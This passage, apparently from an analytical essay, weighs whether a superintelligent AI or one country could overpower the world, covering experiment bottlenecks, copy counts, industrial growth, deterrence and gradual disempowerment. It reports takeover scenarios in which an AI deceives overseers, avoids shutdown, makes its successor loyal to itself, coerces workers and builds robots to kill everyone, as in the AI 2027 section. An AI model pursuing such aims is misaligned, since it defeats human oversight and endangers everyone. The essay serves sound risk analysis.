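Yudkowsky and Soares reply that better thinking would also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. An AI could find the answer in old data, run many tests at once, or combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards. If it couldn't decide between two theories, it could build a device that would work under either. They point out that engineers already work differently when tests are expensive. Software developers try things and fix what breaks, while space probe engineers put far more effort into getting everything right before launch.

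Another of their examples is Einstein's theory of general relativity. It explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful physicists had good reason to believe it before anyone tested it during an eclipse. But astronomers had been recording Mercury's movements for centuries. Nobody has a comparable record of how thousands of molecular tools behave on different surfaces, so an AI would not have those measurements to reinterpret.

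AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates both sides of the disagreement. It can predict in minutes a shape that might take a laboratory months to measure. But it learned to do so from roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about 50 years.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests asking how much a task benefits from extra intelligence and what else it needs. The limits he discusses include the speed at which cells and animals grow, data that don't exist, and chaotic systems that are hard for anyone to predict. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days of useful prediction.

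Chaos probably limits an inventor less than a forecaster, because an inventor can choose designs that behave predictably. Slow experiments and missing data are harder to avoid. Amodei expects powerful AI to find ways around some of these limits, and to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal speed, a much smaller speedup than one might expect from an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people.

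### What has AI done in laboratories?

AI has made its fastest progress where computers can check the answers. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes programs and tests them automatically, found a way to multiply certain 4×4 grids of numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than a method from 1969. It could test huge numbers of candidates without physical experiments. AI has gone much further in mathematics since then, but a superintelligence that excelled at mathematics could still have to wait for chemical reactions to finish.

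Evidence from laboratories is more mixed. In February 2025, Google reported that its "AI co-scientist" had taken two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent about ten years reaching the same explanation. But the team had already published some of the clues and had done the experiments that confirmed the answer. The AI saved thinking time, but it's unclear how much laboratory time it would have saved.

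Drug development shows that a new technology can still take a long time to test after it has been designed. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a biological target and a drug for a lung disease, and says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. In the trial it published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Better reasoning couldn't have sped up those 12 weeks, and the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. Tiny machines wouldn't need trials in patients, though, so testing would probably delay them less than it delays drugs.

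OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported a closer comparison in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making a protein. GPT-5 cut the cost by about 40%, using more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds. This looks like the parallel testing that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but GPT-5 needed so many tests to improve a process that already worked. A superintelligence would be far more capable than GPT-5 and might have needed only a few hundred.

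### How many experiments would a superintelligence need?

The GPT-5 result suggests that the time an invention takes depends more on the number of rounds of experiments than on the total number of experiments, because each round has to wait for the results of the last one. The same is true of test wafers in a chip factory. The table shows how long an invention would take if experiments caused all the delay.

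| Rounds needed | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 100 | 3 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 19 years | 83 years |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a number, but they expect a short testing phase, which fits the top left of the table best. Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks superhuman AI systems would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" into a period of very fast progress. If each round of testing took a week, they would have time for about 50 to 100 rounds.

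titotal expects endless problems that researchers would have to work through one step at a time, which suggests hundreds of rounds or more. Lee finds it plausible that even smart AI would need decades to develop a different kind of technology. Amodei's forecast for biology is somewhere in between, since five to ten years would leave time for about 260 to 520 weekly rounds.

It's hard to say which of these is most likely, because no one has got far enough to know what the problems are. But developing replicators within weeks would require very few, very short rounds, and laboratory results so far give little reason to expect that. A timeline of a few years seems much easier to defend if a superintelligence had good robotic laboratories.

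In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano says he thinks other AI systems would transform research, or kill people in more ordinary ways, before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology. If he is right, the first AI able to build replicators would face rivals with technology much better than today's.

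## Would more resources let one AI or one country overpower the rest?

The strength of an AI's rivals matters as much as its own strength. Someone who owned a million robot factories couldn't dominate the world if others owned ten million. Bostrom thinks one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate, because its lead would grow suddenly. Karnofsky thinks AI systems could win by outnumbering people, even if none of them was smarter than a human expert. Tom Davidson thinks one country might outgrow all the others without attacking anybody.

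### A sudden lead

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the time gap between the leading project and the next one. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader will have a superintelligence for almost six months before anyone else does.

According to Robin Hanson's review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Bostrom thought takeoff would probably take between minutes and years, rather than decades. He expected the gaps between projects to resemble those between countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that a very fast takeoff would also leave existing institutions no time to interfere.

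Hanson doubts that a small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. He imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith building an industry for himself and using it to threaten the town. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects the same of AI. If better software makes it easier to write more software, that should help everyone else nearly as much as it helps the leader. A project could hide its discoveries, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for its growth.

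Robin Hanson says most innovation consists of many small improvements (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). In remarks quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he also says that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long. Bostrom's scenario requires a big jump, broad improvement, and lasting secrecy together. But the first two aren't independent, because an AI that could improve itself might produce both.

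A single team would need an enormous increase in productivity to overpower the rest of the world. In a discussion in KatjaGrace's reading group about a team with a billion-dollar budget, Paul Christiano noted that even if the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output. He thought governments would be more likely to seize the assets of a firm this rich than the firm would be to seize theirs. But he also thought that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%.

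Training on a broad range of text improved many skills at once, which weakens Hanson's view of AI as thousands of separate skills. His point about rivals has held up better, since several companies adopted that method within a few years of each other.

One of his readers replied that an AI wouldn't have to build more than everyone else if it could see how to reorganise what already exists. The reader cited Malcolm McLean, who transformed world trade by putting cargo in standard metal boxes, without inventing the ship or the truck. But McLean's competitors could use the same boxes, and he never came close to controlling world trade.

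Another participant in Grace's reading group proposed a better precedent for a small group overpowering a large one, the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred Spaniards won each time. Others objected that the Spanish took leaders hostage, that European diseases killed much of the population, and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. An AI with such allies would need much less industry of its own, but it would depend on people staying divided and not seeing where the alliance was leading.

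### Winning by numbers

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one. Karnofsky therefore argues that whoever trains the first AI that can do a remote worker's job could then use the same computers to run a great many copies of it.

The number of copies that can run for a time *T* is

$$N = \frac{C}{rT}$$

where *C* is the number of calculations that went into training and *r* is the number that one copy needs per second. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumes that *C* is 10³⁰ and *r* is 10¹⁴. Dividing one by the other gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 317 million years. The computers could therefore run 317 million copies for a year. If the training had taken only 100 days, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once.

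He points out that several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces (including reserves), and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Copies don't sleep, so if each worked 168 hours a week, 317 million would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people with full-time jobs.

Karnofsky's result depends on how much computing it takes to train the AI and to run each copy, and both amounts are uncertain. He took his figures from a report by Cotra, but he assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing in her central estimate. Her central estimate would give 32 million copies, or 3 million if training also took a tenth as much computing. He thinks his case would be stronger if human-level AI arrived later, because computers would be more plentiful by then. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI could run about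 7 million digital workers also suggests starting with a smaller number than his.

Even 317 million copies wouldn't be enough to overpower everyone else at first. The United States has slightly more people than that, a huge army and about a quarter of world output, and it can't dominate the rest of the world combined. In Karnofsky's account, the first copies would earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions. Renting more computers would run into the competition and rising rents that any growing population of copies would face, but running more copies on each computer would help even if no one sold them another chip.

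The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to equating intelligence with power, which their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* defines as the ability to change one's environment. People today have brains much like those of people 10,000 years ago but are vastly more powerful because of their tools and institutions. A brilliant AI could still control nothing if nobody gave it access to anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people with good tools at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

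The recent fundraising experiment is some evidence against their view of persuasion, since Claude raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. But persuading someone to donate part of a £1 bonus is very different from persuading a general to stage a coup. Their distinction between intelligence and power seems right, and it explains why an escaped AI with no money or machines would be much weaker than its test scores suggest. The distinction is less reassuring about an AI that companies have already put in charge of factories, bank accounts and drones, because that AI would have both money and machines.

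Another common objection is that rival AI systems would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the systems all had goals that differed from humans' and were willing to work together. He assumes they would cooperate, so his calculation can't show how likely that is. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they all came from OpenAI. Nobody has yet seen AI systems from rival developers conspire on anything like that scale.

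### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson sets out his argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of recent history, countries have grown at roughly steady rates, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. He expects growth to keep speeding up once machines can do all the work, which would let larger economies pull away from smaller ones. In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y₀* reaches

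$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

after *t* years, where *k* is a constant. This makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy.

Suppose two isolated countries have economies that grow at rates proportional to their size. One is twice as large as the other, so it starts out growing at 4% a year while the smaller grows at 2%. After 20 years, the larger has grown fivefold and the smaller by two-thirds, so the larger is now six times the size of the smaller. Five years later, the formula gives the larger country infinite output. No real economy could reach that, but the gap could become very large before physical limits slowed the leader down.

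A country can also outgrow others at a steady rate, if it automates first. The world economy has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900, according to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. If a leader with a share *s* of world output doubles every *a* years and everyone else doubles every *b* years, the leader overtakes the rest combined after

$$t = \frac{\log_2\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{b}}$$

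years. The table assumes that everyone else doubles every 20 years.

| Leader's starting share | Leader doubles every | Years to pass the rest combined | Years to reach 99% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Year | 2.1 | 9 |
| 20% | Two years | 4.4 | 19 |
| 1% | Year | 7.0 | 14 |
| 1% | Two years | 14.7 | 29 |

The rows that start at 1% are more realistic for the next few decades, because the estimates of yearly doubling are for fully automated industry, and no country could automate its whole economy at once. A small automated sector would still need only about five more years than a country with a fifth of world output.

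The leader's advantage shrinks quickly if others copy its technology. In the next table, the leader starts with 20% and doubles every year. Everyone else doubles every 20 years until they copy the technology, and every year after that.

| Rivals copy the technology after | Leader's share from then on |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 2 years | 48% |
| 3 years | 64% |
| 5 years | 87% |

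A one-year lead would leave the leader with a third of world output and no prospect of getting more. Binder says a two-year lead means four times the production, which is true against one rival that started at the same size. If the rest of the world started out four times as large as the leader, a two-year lead would only make their output almost exactly equal.

Other countries could also trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded freely and had the same technology, it would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the US share to about 70%. He must be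 multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's, since a share of a quarter can't rise eightfold. A bloc could pass half more easily, and the United States and its allies already produce more than that.

Germany and the United States copied British industry and eventually overtook it, which weakens Britain as a precedent for one country overpowering the rest.

Dependence on foreign suppliers would also slow the leader down. Davidson imagines that if trade stopped suddenly after AI could do all human work, every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, so it could accept the loss and still outgrow everyone else. It might not have to accept the loss, because the threat of ending trade would help it negotiate better terms. This argument holds only if every country loses about the same proportion of its output. If the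 leader couldn't replace ASML's chipmaking machines and its rivals could still buy them, the leader would fall behind.

Davidson considers copying the strongest objection. The leader could prevent copying only by stopping its own companies from selling their best products abroad, which would cost them a lot of money. He thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, which might come from an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries or from a small group that had seized power.

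Allies would have reason to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners combined to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold such an alliance together, and a single country's government could forbid its regions from breaking away.

A leader could also use a temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would be very hard to catch up with. It isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the resources in space. But a country that had already pulled far ahead could use them to make its lead permanent.

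### How long do leads last?

Leads in AI models have been short. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal olympiad scores within days of each other. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Forethought notes that such systems became much easier to reproduce just from OpenAI's announcement, which included a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power to answer.

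Estimates of how far AI models lag behind the leaders on average depend on the method. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models, and that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Both estimates cover only released models, so they would not show a large lead held by a company that kept its best system private.

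Leads in hardware are larger and last longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, while China had about 15%. The most advanced chips still depend on TSMC and ASML. But these advantages are spread across different countries, so an AI or country that wanted to dominate would have to win over, buy out or replace companies that can also deal with its rivals.

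In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether a six-month lead in AI could be enough to overpower other countries. Kokotajlo argued that copying happens at human speed. If an AI made a country's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Six months at that speed would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and he thinks a lead of 20 to 40 years in military technology has been enough to beat much larger countries.

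Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would also have AI, which should speed up copying about as much as it speeds up invention. Kokotajlo agreed, provided their AI was as good, but he thought an AI six months behind might be around 100 times slower at research. By the end, Davidson found it plausible that a country in this position could outgrow the rest of the world, though he was less sure than Kokotajlo.

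They differ mostly about how quickly factories could multiply. If industry doubles every *a* years, a lead of *L* years multiplies the leader's relative production by 2^(*L*/*a*). A six-month lead multiplies it by 1.4 with yearly doubling and by 64 with monthly doubling. The latter would raise a country's share of world output from a fifth to about 94%. Davidson accepts that a leader with more than half of the world's useful factories and machines after six months could outgrow everyone. To get there from a fifth, it would have to double them about every three months. Estimates based on existing industry are several times slower, so Kokotajlo's scenario seems to need new production technology, such as the nanotechnology he thinks has more than a 5% chance of arriving within three months.

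ASML was the hardest case for them. Davidson thought it could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and do business with the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo suggested that the leading company could steal ASML's data, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for someone else, and build its own machines within six months. Building the machines that quickly looks very optimistic, since six months would leave time for only about two rounds of finished test chips.

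*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) challenged the view that slower progress would spread among many projects and that coalitions would contain the front-runner. Within months, Kokotajlo concluded that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. He explained the flaw and offered an improved version of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

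### Why a short lead in models could become a long lead in industry

A country could copy the leader's AI in months, but it would still have to build its own industry. Suppose it received the AI six months late and then, because it lacked chips or machine tools, took three years longer than the leader to build its first automated factories. It would be three and a half years behind, and if automated industry doubled every year, the leader would have 11 times as much.

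History gives some reason to expect delays of this kind. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. The gap grew even though steam engines and power stations stopped being secret long ago, so knowing how a technology works evidently isn't enough without the capital, skills and institutions to use it.

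The country that has the best AI models might not lead in industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one. If it got the technology six months late but built its factories two years faster, it would end up a year and a half ahead, with 2.8 times the production. If American companies lead in AI, Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, an American AI would tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and the German government could tax them.

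A company would find it harder than a country to overpower the rest. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of it, the company's capital would have to double nine times to pass everyone else's. If it doubled every month, this would take nine months, and the company might keep its monopoly that long. With yearly doubling, the company would need nine years, and its government would have strong reason to step in during that time.

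### Would nuclear weapons stop the leader?

More production doesn't necessarily bring more control. The Forethought discussion includes the claim that an economy twice as large as its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from about how long economies have taken to double. The United States' economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, so by that rule it would be more than a century ahead. It clearly isn't, partly because Russia can copy technology and already has many of the weapons that matter most.

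Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, use the same two countries to argue that nuclear weapons would limit the country leading in AI. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, they say that a country can't force a nuclear power to give up its territory or government while that power could still retaliate. The leading country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut them off from whoever gives the orders, or shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation.

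Submarines make the first option especially hard. They are quiet, the ocean is vast, and radar barely works under water. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing just one could make the attack a disaster. If the leader had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. A breakthrough in detection might improve those odds by exposing every submarine at once. But the leader couldn't test the attack beforehand, and the other side could use decoys or jam the leader's sensors.

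Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, answers that cost has protected the defender more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can build more retaliatory missiles than the attacker can afford to stop. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leader in AI by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The leader could then afford large satellite constellations to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

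His figures suggest this would be difficult. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In his example of a clear advantage, interceptors cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold cut. He also reports that research and office costs make up about half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies. If AI did all of that work for free, rockets would become two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold cut, the cost of building and launching them would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. AI could save some of that by designing cheaper parts, but a saving that large would probably require robots.

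Pimpale's argument becomes much stronger after several years of an industrial explosion, when the leader could build the satellites and interceptors almost without human labour. Binder expects such an economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and to need few soldiers to use them. But rivals would see the satellites going up, and they could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's data centres or attack before this defence was ready. Winter-Levy worries more about advances rivals couldn't see, such as an AI that suddenly got much better at finding mobile missile launchers in data the leader already had.

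Deterrence offers less protection against a country that never attacks. A nuclear power could threaten war over an invasion, but it would find it much harder to threaten war over how fast another country's factories were growing. It might still do so if it thought its survival was at stake. Davidson deliberately leaves that possibility out of his economic argument.

### A lone AI, a country or many AIs together

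The same objection can be decisive against one contender and nearly irrelevant to another.

| Objection | A lone AI | A country | Many AIs acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation is spread out | Strong, unless takeoff is very sudden | Weaker, because a country has many innovators | Weak, because they would do most of the innovating |
| Rivals have similar AI | Strong | Strong if they copy within a year or two | Fails if the rivals' AIs join in |
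| Intelligence isn't power | Strong while it controls little | Weak, because a government already has power | Depends on how much people have handed over |
| Nuclear deterrence | Uncertain, because its copies may be hard to target | Strong against conquest, weaker against outgrowing | Weak if they run the armed forces |
| Trade is cheaper than conquest | Strong at first | Strong against war, but trade can help a leader outgrow others | Weaker as robots replace workers |
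| Suppliers are abroad | Strong | A delay of months or years | Weak if they also work for the suppliers |

The argument from trade is that buying what one needs usually costs less than fighting for it. A country that invaded Taiwan to get TSMC's chips, instead of buying them, might find the factories destroyed and the engineers gone. An AI would similarly have reason to keep paying human workers as long as it gained more from them than from replacing them. That reason weakens as machines improve. If an AI earned 100 units a year by trading with the owners of a piece of land, and its robots could produce 10,000 units there, it could gain far more by taking the land, provided nobody could punish it for doing so.

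Peaceful trade can also end in domination. Kokotajlo compares Davidson's German factories to the mines, railways and plantations that European colonisers built in Africa, America and India. He says much of that involved peaceful trade but didn't leave both sides equally powerful. Davidson called the comparison "chilling", though he thought the German government would get a real share through its power to tax.

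Trade and deterrence offer little protection if people have already put AI systems in charge of both sides' militaries. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers a time when AI does every physical task better without human help, including making more AI. Every country would then rely on a fully automated military, and she thinks it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. She is probably right if the systems act together. If they serve rival owners or have conflicting aims of their own, one country's AI might report that another's was planning a takeover.

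## Would an AI have to be independent of people before it could take control?

Even an AI that controlled every army would need electricity, and in 2026 people run the power stations. Some forecasters find this reassuring. If an AI killed or crippled humanity, most power stations would stop within weeks, and the AI would stop with them. To survive, it would first have to build machines to replace the workers, which would probably take years. People would have time to notice and respond, because mines, chip factories and millions of robots are hard to hide.

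This is a strong argument that no AI could kill everyone in the near future and keep running. Cotra adds that an AI trying to take over soon would be trying to make itself more self-sufficient, which people could watch for. But people can see robots being built without knowing who will end up controlling them. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that millions of ordinary robots could be "a software update away" from working for a hostile AI.

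### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

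The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. It couldn't rule out extinction from pathogens, but couldn't tell whether it was likely. Geoengineering looked capable of causing extinction, although it was unclear how AI would contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

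In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't detect it
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The AI would need to operate without people because some communities would survive the initial disaster, and it would have to keep acting against them after the workers who maintained it had died.

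These requirements overlap. An AI with millions of capable robots, for example, would have gone a long way towards meeting both the second and the fourth. The fourth is less demanding than Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, since the AI would only have to outlast the final survivors, not keep making chips for centuries. This difference would matter if an AI didn't care what happened to it afterwards, but most goals would give it a reason to keep running, because it could then do more to achieve them.

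### Control takes much less than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It pointed out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The group argues that an AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

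One reader objected that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. The objection is fair, but it also means that RAND's findings offer little reassurance about control. The Dutch example also has a weakness, because Germany had already invaded with a large army, and an AI would need a comparable force of people or machines.

A railway strike later in the same occupation suggests that workers can have limited leverage even over a ruler who depends on them. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed. They also blocked food shipments to the western cities for weeks, which helped cause a famine that killed around 20,000 people. The Germans needed only a small part of the railway, while the Dutch needed nearly all of it. An AI might similarly need only a few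 power stations and data centres in a country whose people needed the whole grid.

### How could an AI keep people working?

Most of the people who sustain AI would only have to keep doing their current jobs. Power station staff supply electricity to both hospitals and data centres, so an AI could keep their labour by leaving the economy running and letting employers pay them as usual. An AI that controlled much of the economy could afford the wages of everyone who sustains it. If 20 million people do so and earn an average of $30,000 a year, those wages total $600 billion, about half of one per cent of world output.

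Persuasion seems a less reliable way to keep people working for an AI for years, because its measured effects on donations and political opinions faded within months. But the AI wouldn't need most people's support as long as they didn't resist it. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate the media so well that people never tried to resist.

Coercion is harder on a large scale. An AI could blackmail a few engineers, but to force millions of people to work it would need guards. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse orders. Armed robots and automated surveillance would remove that limit. An AI might therefore be able to coerce millions of miners and electricians long before it could replace them, because it would only need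 to automate the police and the army.

Legitimate authority may be the best way for an AI to get people to carry out its instructions. People usually follow instructions from managers, ministries and courts without asking who drafted them. If a president followed an AI's advice on every decision, the orders would still carry the president's signature. Lee doesn't expect people to tolerate an AI that directs a whole society through earpieces. He may be right, but people might not object to an AI that set their work schedules and approved their permits.

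The number of workers an AI needs affects which of these methods would be enough. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or "willing defectors" becomes very relevant to takeover scenarios. The table shows what share of the world's eight billion people an AI would have to recruit, and how much that share rises if only one person in a thousand has the skills it needs.

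| Workers needed | If anyone can do the work | If one person in 1,000 has the skills |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 400 | More than exist |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8,000 |

An AI that needed a thousand unskilled helpers could almost certainly find them. Skilled helpers would be harder to find and would have more power over the AI. A thousand irreplaceable engineers could halt it by stopping work, whereas losing a thousand helpers out of 20 million would hardly affect it.

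If Lee is right that AI will keep needing tens of millions of people around the world, a secret group of helpers would not be enough, and an AI could rule only if most people went on doing their jobs. Its rule would then have to look much like an ordinary government or economy.

### People build the robots themselves

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how an AI might become independent with people's help. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains an AI called Agent-4. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from the ones its developers intended. Its aims are to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of it are running at about 50 times human thinking speed.

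The company and the government have agreed on an emergency system for shutting down data centres, but Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from them. As long as it seems trustworthy, people will keep giving it more responsibility. They even let it design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) outlines one of the scenario's two endings, in which OpenBrain keeps racing. The US government deploys the AI throughout the military and in policymaking, and the AI persuades people that national security requires giving it an even larger role. By then the government is unlikely to shut it down. The AI directs a huge robot-building programme, and once it has enough robots, it kills everyone.

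In the scenario, people notice the robot factories but welcome them because they want to stay ahead of China. This is a good answer to the claim that people would notice an AI preparing to do without them.

The scenario's precedent for such fast production is the Second World War, when American industry went from nothing to one bomber an hour in three years. The Ford plant that reached this rate made B-24s. Each weighed about 16 tonnes empty, as much as 230 humanoid robots of 70 kilograms. By weight, one bomber an hour is equivalent to about two million robots a year, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach by the end of 2030. Weight is a crude measure, however, because a robot's scarcest parts are its precision gears.

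Sceptics mainly doubt the speed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a contributor to the scenario expects a shortage of computing power, which could slow AI research, and delays from regulation and factory construction, which could slow automation. These are good reasons to doubt the scenario's dates. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

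But delays wouldn't necessarily make the route safer. If the robots took 15 years to build instead of two, people would have longer to find out that the AI was misaligned, but also longer to hand over work they couldn't easily take back. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find several warning signs but no proof, because their tests also give false alarms. More time would help if they could improve those tests faster than the economy came to rely on the AI.

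### Could people lose control without a takeover?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if no AI deceived anyone or planned to seize power. They observe that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and can often ignore them more easily.

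If AI did most of the work, governments could get their money from AI companies and keep order with machines. Few people would have to choose this outcome, because companies and governments that kept people in charge could fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment.

People could become much less powerful without becoming poorer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of output that goes to wages falls from 60% to 6%. Workers as a group would earn the same total as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't afford necessities.

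AI's dependence on people stops it from killing its maintenance workers, and also gives people everyday influence. They would lose that influence gradually, as machines took over one job after another, rather than all at once when machines took over the last job. People might feel well off as this happened. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues show, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

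One remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Norway gives some reason for optimism, since it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs citizens to work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

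Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while society is in upheaval. Mass unemployment could cut the spending that pays for new data centres, and angry voters could block their construction. This is a good objection to scenarios in which people quickly become destitute, but it's less convincing against relative disempowerment, where the economy grows and most people have little reason to revolt.

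### Could people cut the power?

As long as AI depends on people, they could in principle refuse to supply what it needs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends containing an out-of-control AI by targeting the infrastructure it depends on, including data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. The aim would be to stop it from operating freely, which is easier than erasing every copy. A few copies stuck on isolated computers wouldn't matter much.

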